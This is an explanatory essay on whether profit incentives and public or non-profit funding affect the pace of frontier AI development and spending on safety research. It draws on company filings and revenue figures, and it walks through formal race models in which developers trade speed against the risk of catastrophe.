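# Profit, public funding and the pace of AI development: effects on capability races and on money for safety research

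## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A handful of companies build most of the world's most capable AI systems and sell access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend almost entirely on that business, while Google and Meta build rival systems inside much older businesses. All of them do capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which makes the systems less likely to cause harm. Both kinds of research draw on the same engineers, computers and money.

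Many people who think the balance is wrong blame the profit incentive, meaning the private money that a developer or its investors expect to gain from an action, such as releasing a stronger model before a rival does. They say it has drawn companies into a capability race, in which each developer gains by being ahead of the others, so each goes faster than they would all choose if they decided together. If profit keeps the race going, which not everyone accepts, weakening the incentive or paying for AI with public or charitable money should slow development and free resources for safety research that will not make money soon.

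Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported critics' view that developers talk about oversight and restraint but have a financial incentive worth trillions of dollars to keep going, which the critics expect to prevail. Investors are the source of the pressure. A company that wants a valuation in the trillions has to keep producing better models to justify it, and has to outpace competitors to earn back what it spends on computing. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, summarised an academic version of this argument by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. They modelled firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (systems that match or beat people across a wide range of mental work) and assumed that a firm cannot spend the same resources on both speed and safety. In the model, each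 firm moves a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter.

Anthropic's prospectus gives the critics some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

Others think that the market, backed by the courts, already gives companies enough reason to be careful. Mills counts President Trump among those who expect a safe future for AI and who point to civil or criminal liability for companies that fail to make their products safe. This argument is more about penalties than rewards, but it also applies to the profit motive, since a company that expects to pay for accidents, or to lose customers over them, has a selfish reason to prevent them. Anthropic has told prospective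 shareholders something similar. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that its models might develop faster than its safeguards, and that the resulting incidents, regulation and loss of reputation could hurt the business. This is weak evidence, because lawyers write such lists to cover every eventuality, and this one ran to 93 pages.

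States also compete over AI. In a post that Mills quotes, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow the technology down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of economic and strategic importance, and that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its developers if it thinks other countries are not adopting comparable ones. This argument implies that ownership makes no difference, since a ministry developing AI in competition with another country's ministry would have a reason to hurry even without shareholders. Neither Trump nor the report states that conclusion.

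### Four claims that can come apart

The proposal to take profit out of AI combines four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

1. Weaker profit incentives slow development.
2. Public or non-profit money slows development.
3. Public or non-profit money reaches safety research that brings no early return.
4. It does so better than market arrangements would, meaning customer demand, liability, taxes and subsidies.

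People run the first two together most often. A tax on AI profits would weaken the profit incentive: the same developers would stay in the field with less to win. Public money need not take anything away from them. If a government pays for a new laboratory while every company keeps its investors, the race has gained a runner, and in the Chicago model an extra firm makes the others put more into speed. Yet the same researchers found that a government-sponsored project could make private competitors more cautious, provided its designers put safety ahead of speed. So the effect turns on what the public laboratory is for, and on whether it replaces a company or joins the queue behind one. (These are deductions from assumptions. Nobody has measured either effect on AI developers this way.)

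The third claim can hold when the second fails, since a government could fund safety research generously while companies carried on at the same pace. It can also fail when the first holds, because slower development isn't automatically safer. A developer that loses revenue has to cut something, and research that won't earn money soon is an obvious candidate. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found a related effect in their model. When only a few firms compete, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can then afford to pursue both capability and safety.

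The fourth claim is the hardest to test because it needs a comparison. Suppose a programme of grants pays for a hundred new safety researchers. That supports the third claim, but testing the fourth also requires working out how many researchers the companies would have hired under a stricter liability law, or with a tax credit that cost the same as the grants.

### Some economic vocabulary

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so the actor does not take it into account. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, which is not part of the developer's cost of making the product. Developers can also impose externalities on each other. Anthropic warned its investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could lead to a public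 backlash and sweeping regulation affecting all of them.

A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they paid for it, so private buyers pay for too little of it. A published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users would be a public good, because even developers that contributed nothing to the work could use it.

Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its maker can keep. A developer keeps a good part of the value of a model that writes better software, because it can charge for every use, but almost none of the value of a safety test that it gives away. This matters for the third claim because appropriability varies across safety research. Work that stops a chatbot from making things up helps sell the chatbot, so a company may well fund it unprompted. The case for public money is strongest where appropriability is low.

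Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another:

elasticity of research spending with respect to expected revenue = (% change in research spending) ÷ (% change in expected revenue)

As a hypothetical example, if developers cut capability research by 5% in response to a 10% fall in expected revenue, the elasticity would be 0.5. The first claim is that the elasticity is well above zero. Whether a modest tax would have a noticeable effect depends on how far above zero it is.

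Public money crowds in private spending on an activity when it raises that spending, and crowds it out when it replaces it. Suppose a government gives a $10 million grant for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The grant crowds out private money if a company closes its own $10 million team in response, and crowds it in if the company hires people to build on the results. If crowding out is complete, total spending on safety stays the same, even if the public budget is large.

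### Who owns a developer, and who pays

The words "private", "public" and "non-profit" hide several different arrangements.

| Form | Where the money comes from | What the funders can take out | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Anyone who buys shares on a stock exchange | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Alphabet, the parent of Google |
| Venture-funded company | Private investors who buy stakes before a listing | A gain when the company lists or someone buys it | OpenAI |
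| Public benefit corporation | The same investors as any other company | The same, but directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Non-profit | Donations, grants, sometimes sales | Nothing: it may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners | LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation in Montreal |
| State laboratory | Taxes | No private return; the government sets the aims | The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models |
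| Grant | A government, foundation or company, for a set piece of work | Usually only the results | A university team that studies how models work inside |

The rows overlap. A grant is a way of paying, and its recipient may have any of the other forms. "Public benefit corporation" describes directors' duties, while "listed" and "venture-funded" describe where the capital comes from, so a company can be both listed and a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. It joined the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News, in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

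Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, says that the company's legal form obliges it to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake and which can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

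How much this restrains the profit incentive is an open question. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can still profit from any rise in the share price. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* pointed out that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. There is little precedent, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and do not build anything like frontier AI.

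### How large the profit incentive is now

Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company has had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its amended filing lists revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months, up about 1,200% on a year earlier (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). The company also publishes a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. Anthropic said this was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $30 billion by April 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, 2026). It reached about $81 billion on 31 October, according to the filing covered in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same filing, the company warns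 that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, 2026).

OpenAI's revenue figures come from both named and unnamed sources. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said in a November interview that the company ended the third quarter with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. The figure for the end of November, also $50 billion, comes from unnamed people whom the Wall Street Journal interviewed, in a report that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). One of them said that was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites one unnamed person for the revenue earned in the third quarter itself, $10 billion.

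An incorrect figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue circulated earlier in the autumn. Business Today, in *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), traced it to investors who added the 70% growth that OpenAI reported to them to a $40 billion baseline, using Anthropic's method of calculation, which differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI calculates its figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Comparing the companies by quarterly revenue, roughly $17 billion against $10 billion, avoids this problem, though the $10 billion figure depends on a single anonymous source.

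None of this is profit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had swung back to an operating loss. Financial Express puts the loss at $567 million, after operating income of $974 million the quarter before. The company's net loss was far larger, about $104 billion over nine months, mostly because of accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and derivatives. *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026) relayed a report, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

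If money drives these companies, it does so through expected profit, and investors' valuations are a better guide to that than current earnings. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. These valuations are shaky, since shortly before the listing the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, less than a tenth of its market value after the first day.

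A race depends on how much a developer gains by being ahead, which even an accurate valuation doesn't measure. That gain could be small in a rich industry where everyone prospers. The evidence that it is large is only suggestive, since it consists of two episodes as explained by insiders and one commentator. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, which the Journal's sources attributed largely to the lacklustre debut of GPT-6's successor, GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter mainly to rivals' better models, though he notes that some people blame the season. If these explanations are right, customers move their spending to the best model within months, and a developer that falls behind loses substantial revenue.

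### What the International AI Safety Report concludes about incentives

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report makes no policy recommendations. On incentives, its writers cautiously lean towards the critics' view. Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the level of risk reduction that would be best for society. The mismatch grows when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Competition makes it worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one.

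Bengio and colleagues are also doubtful about liability, the remedy that Trump and others have in mind. Victims can already sue under existing law, but Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether that law suits the technology. A court may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice because developers keep much of their risk management private and because responsibility is spread across the firm that built the model, the firm that built an application on it, the firm that deployed it and the user.

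The word "may" is warranted in these passages, because the discussion of market failures does not estimate how much safety work competition displaces or compare companies with developers under public or non-profit ownership. Some of the facts in the report also do not fit a simple account of profit's effects. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks from more capable models, and most such initiatives were voluntary. But Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that current practices reduce risk in the real world, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to show how consistently companies apply them. Without such records, researchers cannot compare the number of accidents at developers that pursue profit to different degrees, and much of what they offer instead comes from theory, laboratory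 experiments and the history of other industries.

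## Race models: how the reward for arriving first sets the pace

Economists have modelled races for inventions for decades. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace the field to papers from around 1980 by Loury, by Lee and Wilde, and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, in which each firm decides once how much to invest in research. Later models let firms observe one another, so a firm that had fallen behind could overtake the leader or give up. In these patent races, the worst outcome for a firm is losing. Models of AI races add a possible disaster that research makes more likely and that harms winners and losers alike.

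*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it is also the prize for winning, since it is the difference in value between a team's own success and a rival's.

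Suppose the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and if it does win, its system is now less safe. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), which gives

probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

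as long as μ is smaller than en. (Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.) With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability is 50%, and halving e takes it to zero. With five teams, halving e only takes it from 80% to 60%. So a smaller prize helps, though less in a crowded field.

In the model, the risk rises when each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. With two teams and the same starting values, the formulas give a risk of 67% instead of 50%.

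The developers each choose once, all at the same time. Because the race has no duration, the model is little use for studying how fast developers go or whether extra time would make them safer.

### A race with a clock

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a November preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, models three identical developers during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

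Each developer's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the developer does. The developer divides it between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each developer chooses only the share for capability research, which stays constant throughout. Returns to research diminish, so quadrupling its computing power only doubles its pace. A developer that puts 50% into capability research finishes in 18 months, and one that puts in 25% finishes in 22.1 months.

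All the developers share the risk of a catastrophe (a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI). Some of the danger comes from using a powerful system, and it builds up with every month of use. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge lowers both dangers and accumulates over time. A year's accumulation cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer at that level.

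Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, V, and measures it in units of H, the total hazard over the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant, so an H of 1.39 means a 75% probability. If V is 8.3% a month, an extra month lowers H by 0.083, not the probability by 8.3 percentage points.

If no catastrophe happens, every developer keeps a stake worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Arriving early improves the odds without settling the matter. With Gan's numbers, a developer that arrives a year before two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together. Each developer then maximises

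(probability that nobody causes a catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where T is its arrival date, p is its chance of winning the prize, and r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later money worth less. Only a few symbols matter for the result.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Discount rate | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How strongly arrival dates decide who wins; each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 a month |
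| Π | The prize, which goes to one developer | 3B |
| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| V | Reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay | Depends on the pace |

Now take a developer that is deciding whether to arrive a month later. Its delay lowers the industry's hazard by V/N, because its own work accounts for one Nth of the total. In exchange it loses r through discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning the prize. It is indifferent when

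V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying through by N gives Gan's condition for the pace of the race:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Developers accept another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least the amount on the right-hand side. The first term, Nr, would be just r if each developer took into account the protection that its caution gives the others, so the excess is an externality. The second term comes from the prize. When one developer improves its odds of winning, its rivals' odds fall, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from this part of the competition.

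With the baseline numbers, Nr is 0.75% and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, so the hurdle is 8.25% a month. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule that set one research share for all three developers. Under such a rule, the hurdle would be r alone, or 0.25% a month, because somebody wins the prize whatever the common pace and the rule includes all of the hazard.

### What a smaller prize does

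Weakening the incentive to arrive first has a large effect in this model. If the prize share falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and κ does not change, the hurdle becomes 0.75% + 3.75%, or 4.5%.

| Case in Gan's model | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize share halved to 0.25 | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
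| Arrival date has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research falls by more than four fifths when the hurdle falls by less than half. That is because V changes slowly over this range, so developers have to slow down a lot before another month stops being worthwhile. The takeoff period stretches much less, since computing power keeps growing. Gan also works out the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. It gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe, almost the same as halving the prize share.

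If B stays the same, halving the prize share from 0.5 to 0.25 requires the prize, Π, to fall by two thirds. The share is 0.5 when Π is three times B and 0.25 when Π equals B.

The formula also implies that an ordinary profits tax would not slow the race. A 30% tax on everything the developers earn would shrink both Π and B by 30%, leaving their ratio, and therefore the pace, unchanged. The pace depends on how much more the winner gets than the others. A tax that fell mainly on the largest winner would lower π, and so would anything that raised the value of coming second. Customers who readily switch to a later and better model would lower κ, because an early lead would count for less.

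That conclusion depends on two simplifications. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the size of the prize, but investors pay for data centres because they expect a return, and a tax that deterred them would slow everyone. The payoff also excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff period. Current sales could slow the race or speed it up, since serving customers takes chips away from research, but a company that falls behind a rival's model loses customers quickly, as OpenAI seems to have found this autumn.

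The common rule is a benchmark, and nobody has adopted one. The closest existing agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in the model, because each developer would gain as much from speeding up as before. A voluntary promise to go at the common rule's pace wouldn't hold either, because any developer that kept its research low would still be tempted to speed up.

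### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are judgments, not measurements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing developers put 50% of their computing into research, and chooses κ to produce that share. This makes the argument for the prize's importance partly circular. At a 50% research share, the value of a month is 8.3%, discounting and the externality can account for only 0.75%, and the prize is the only other thing in the model that can explain the rest. Real developers may hurry for reasons the model leaves out, such as a belief that the world is safer if they get there before someone less careful.

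The assumed pace also determines only the product of κ and π, so a large prize that depends weakly on arriving first fits as well as a smaller one that depends on it strongly. The value of 0.5 for π is therefore a choice, and we can't use the model to estimate how big the prize in AI is.

Gan finds that the probability of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes over 90% of the gap. If developers instead first start to count in full the hazard that their own research adds, while still competing for the prize, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm it does weighs every gain from speed three times as heavily,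 including its gain from the prize. The fairer number to quote for the contest's share is the average over both orders, 65%.

The average falls further, to 44%, if AI is less dangerous and the model is refitted to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In that version of Gan's model, the externality explains more than the prize does. The racing hurdle is only 1.7% a month, of which about 1 point comes from the prize. Halving the prize share would lower the hurdle to roughly 1.2%, a cut of a bit over a quarter, compared with 45% in the baseline. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, the prize explains nothing, because discounting and the externality alone push developers past a 50% research share. This is a problem for the argument that profit drives the race, since the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report medians of 5 to 10%. Gan reasonably replies that a probability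 conditional on a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an unconditional one, but this doesn't establish how much higher.

The fit also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, when no value of κ makes a 50% research share stable. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so moving through it quickly avoids a lot of exposure. A developer whose rivals chose 50% would therefore do better to go as fast as possible or to slow nearly to a stop. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. The failure is limited, though, because if κ keeps its baseline value, developers race at the 95% limit and removing the contest first still closes about nine tenths of the gap.

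A more basic assumption is that time makes AI safer. Half of the safety learning in the model comes from the passage of time, without any dedicated computing. If safety knowledge did not accumulate at all, V would be negative at every pace and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. People who think safety researchers can learn little until they can study the dangerous systems themselves will think the calculation overstates the benefits of delay.

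Most of these limits leave the direction of the effect unchanged, but the sizes are not very reliable. Gan lists several of the limits and discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft.

### When profit-seeking firms slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each developer chooses its research share only once, so none can slow down on the condition that the others do too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that care only about profit can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed).

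A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate g that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at the rate α and falls with its rival's capability at the rate β, where α is larger than β.

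Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms go at full speed forever, with pacing. In pacing, firms that are level advance together along the safety threshold, and a leader that isn't too far above the threshold waits for its rival to catch up. Which of the two can last depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
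|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms level on the threshold cannot pace forever |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

In the bottom row, the hazard is so high that a leader does better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never will, because it values the added safety more than the part of its lead it gives up. In the middle row, each firm slows down if it expects the other to, and the threat of an all-out race deters either from speeding up. In both cases, a firm can have reason to slow down despite competition, even without government intervention.

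This no longer holds when the risk is low, for a reason that has little to do with rivalry. In the top row, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they would choose to race even if they could decide jointly. The rest of the world might object, since the firms count only their own lost profits and ignore everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms know how large the hazard is. Real companies have to act on their own beliefs about the risk, so executives who underestimate it would race even where pacing would earn them more.

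Profit enters through α, the payoff to getting further. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.4 rules out lasting pacing. If α falls to 1.5, the boundaries drop to 0.25 and 0.75. The weaker incentive makes lasting pacing possible at the same hazard, but not certain, because racing can also last. As in Gan's model, a flat tax on all profits would change nothing, because the boundaries depend on how fast profit grows with capability, not on its level.

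Pacing is also easier to sustain among patient firms when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. The worst danger then comes late in a race, and firms with a lower discount rate give it more weight. This suggests that impatient investors are part of the problem. Faster safety progress also widens the range in which pacing can last, because a firm then gives up less growth by staying safe.

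All this assumes that firms can see each other's progress, but AI developers keep their best models private for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival notices. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work, and it lasts. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive. Pacing survives any lag when hazards are high and fails at any lag when they are low. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

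Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that information made things worse. The teams in their older model choose once and can't react to each other, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can respond to each other can use it to detect cheating. AI developers respond to one another over months and years, so the newer result seems the better guide.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about high risk, because a firm in its model cannot restart once it stops. When the danger is large relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if the other did. With imperfect monitoring, the result is a war of attrition in which each firm holds out, hoping its rival will quit first.

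The theory does not establish which range of hazards OpenAI and Anthropic are in. The model includes only two firms, so it leaves out a third developer that might refuse to join, and safety advances at a fixed rate regardless of who funds it.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think stopping is too risky for any competitor often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If the description is right, promises not to race won't work without enforcement.

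*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues against this view after quoting two people who hold something like it. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so both sides would be tempted to break out of any arms-control agreement. Hunter Ash argued that a country can build a nuclear bomb and keep it for retaliation, whereas people who fear AI think that building the system is the same act as setting it off. A side that held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%.

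The essay's answer is a short calculation. Let W be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, D the size of the loss if it escapes control, and q the probability that it does. If the other side pauses, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and pausing as well is worth zero. Pausing is better when

q > W/(W + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, q has to exceed 50%, which is close to Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

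Others have reached similar conclusions. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest between states a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is preferable for both sides. By contrast, Root (2026) begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

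Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that both descriptions can come out of one model. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. A country that goes at the normal pace while its rival accelerates arrives first with probability x, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

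(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, like the stag hunt, when c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't.

I would not take much comfort from the stag hunt, if this were a bet: racing remains stable in it.

If the other country accelerates, the risk is there whatever you do, and holding back only loses you the chance to be first. Abraham and colleagues therefore find that each country wants to accelerate whenever it believes its rival will, and that the two can cooperate only if they have some way to verify what the other is doing. The philosophy teacher concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. Ash also worried that a rival might build the system in secret, and Fudenberg and Koh's lag makes that worry precise. In the middle range of hazards, both firms would earn more by pacing, but if new models stay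 hidden for too long, neither firm can rely on the other and both race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

The calculation also depends on whose values go into it. A reader of the essay commented that, for the person in charge, building superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks that way has a very large W and would prefer to pause only if the probability of catastrophe were much higher.

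A smaller prize can remove the incentive to accelerate alone. Suppose first place is worth 100 (A), second place is worth 20 (B), x is 0.3 and the cost of accelerating is 10 (c). A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.2 × 80, or 16, which is more than the cost, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If the gap between first and second place is halved, the gain falls to 8, which is less than the cost, and mutual restraint becomes stable if the countries can establish trust. But the players here are countries, and Abraham and colleagues count geopolitical leverage and military advantage among the possible rewards of being first, which a tax on AI companies' profits would not reduce.

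## Models of a public, non-profit or self-restrained developer

A government that wants less profit-seeking in AI can change the aims of an existing company, by buying it or rewriting its charter, or it can build a laboratory of its own. The first option leaves the number of developers unchanged but puts one of them in less of a hurry, while the second adds a developer. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) defines "public AI" as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. That definition would cover a nationalised company as well as a new public laboratory, even one that was rushing to develop AI.

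The two approaches can have opposite effects in models of the race, mostly because the number of developers matters so much.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the Chicago model mentioned earlier. In this model, competition among many firms leads them to favour speed over safety, which makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

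Above a certain number of firms, each of them races even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. Suppose the winner gains 100, AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, including firms that stayed out of the race. With n equally matched firms, each expects 80/n − 20. That is about +7 with three firms, zero with four and −4 with five. But a firm that quits the five-way race still faces the catastrophe that the other four might cause, so it expects −20. It stays in. (Keeping the risk at 20% is generous, since in the real model the risk rises with the number of firms.)

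Dziuda similarly told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could be why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. An industry-wide rule relieves each firm of the pressure to cut safety to keep up, so a firm can want one for selfish reasons.

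*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of when to deploy AGI. It calls the conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and this region grows as the shared catastrophe gets worse. That is hard to reconcile with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms slow down when the hazard is high enough. The difference seems to depend on whether one firm's pause makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's pause does, because the most advanced firm sets the level of danger. But a firm that expects a rival to deploy anyway gains nothing by waiting, however bad the catastrophe would be.

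The effect of extra money also depends on the number of firms. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The safety benefit mentioned earlier appears only below the critical number of firms, and above it extra resources make AGI more dangerous. One plausible reason is that when AGI is closer, firms that expect to gain from it have more to lose by taking risks, while firms that expect to be worse off have less to lose. A subsidy for AI developers could therefore make AGI safer in an industry with few firms and more dangerous in one with many. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors before offering the remaining ones more support.

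### One developer of three slows down

According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. Gan's model of three racing developers suggests that this would not achieve much.

| Restrained developer's computing for capability research | Rivals' response | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopted the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
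|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

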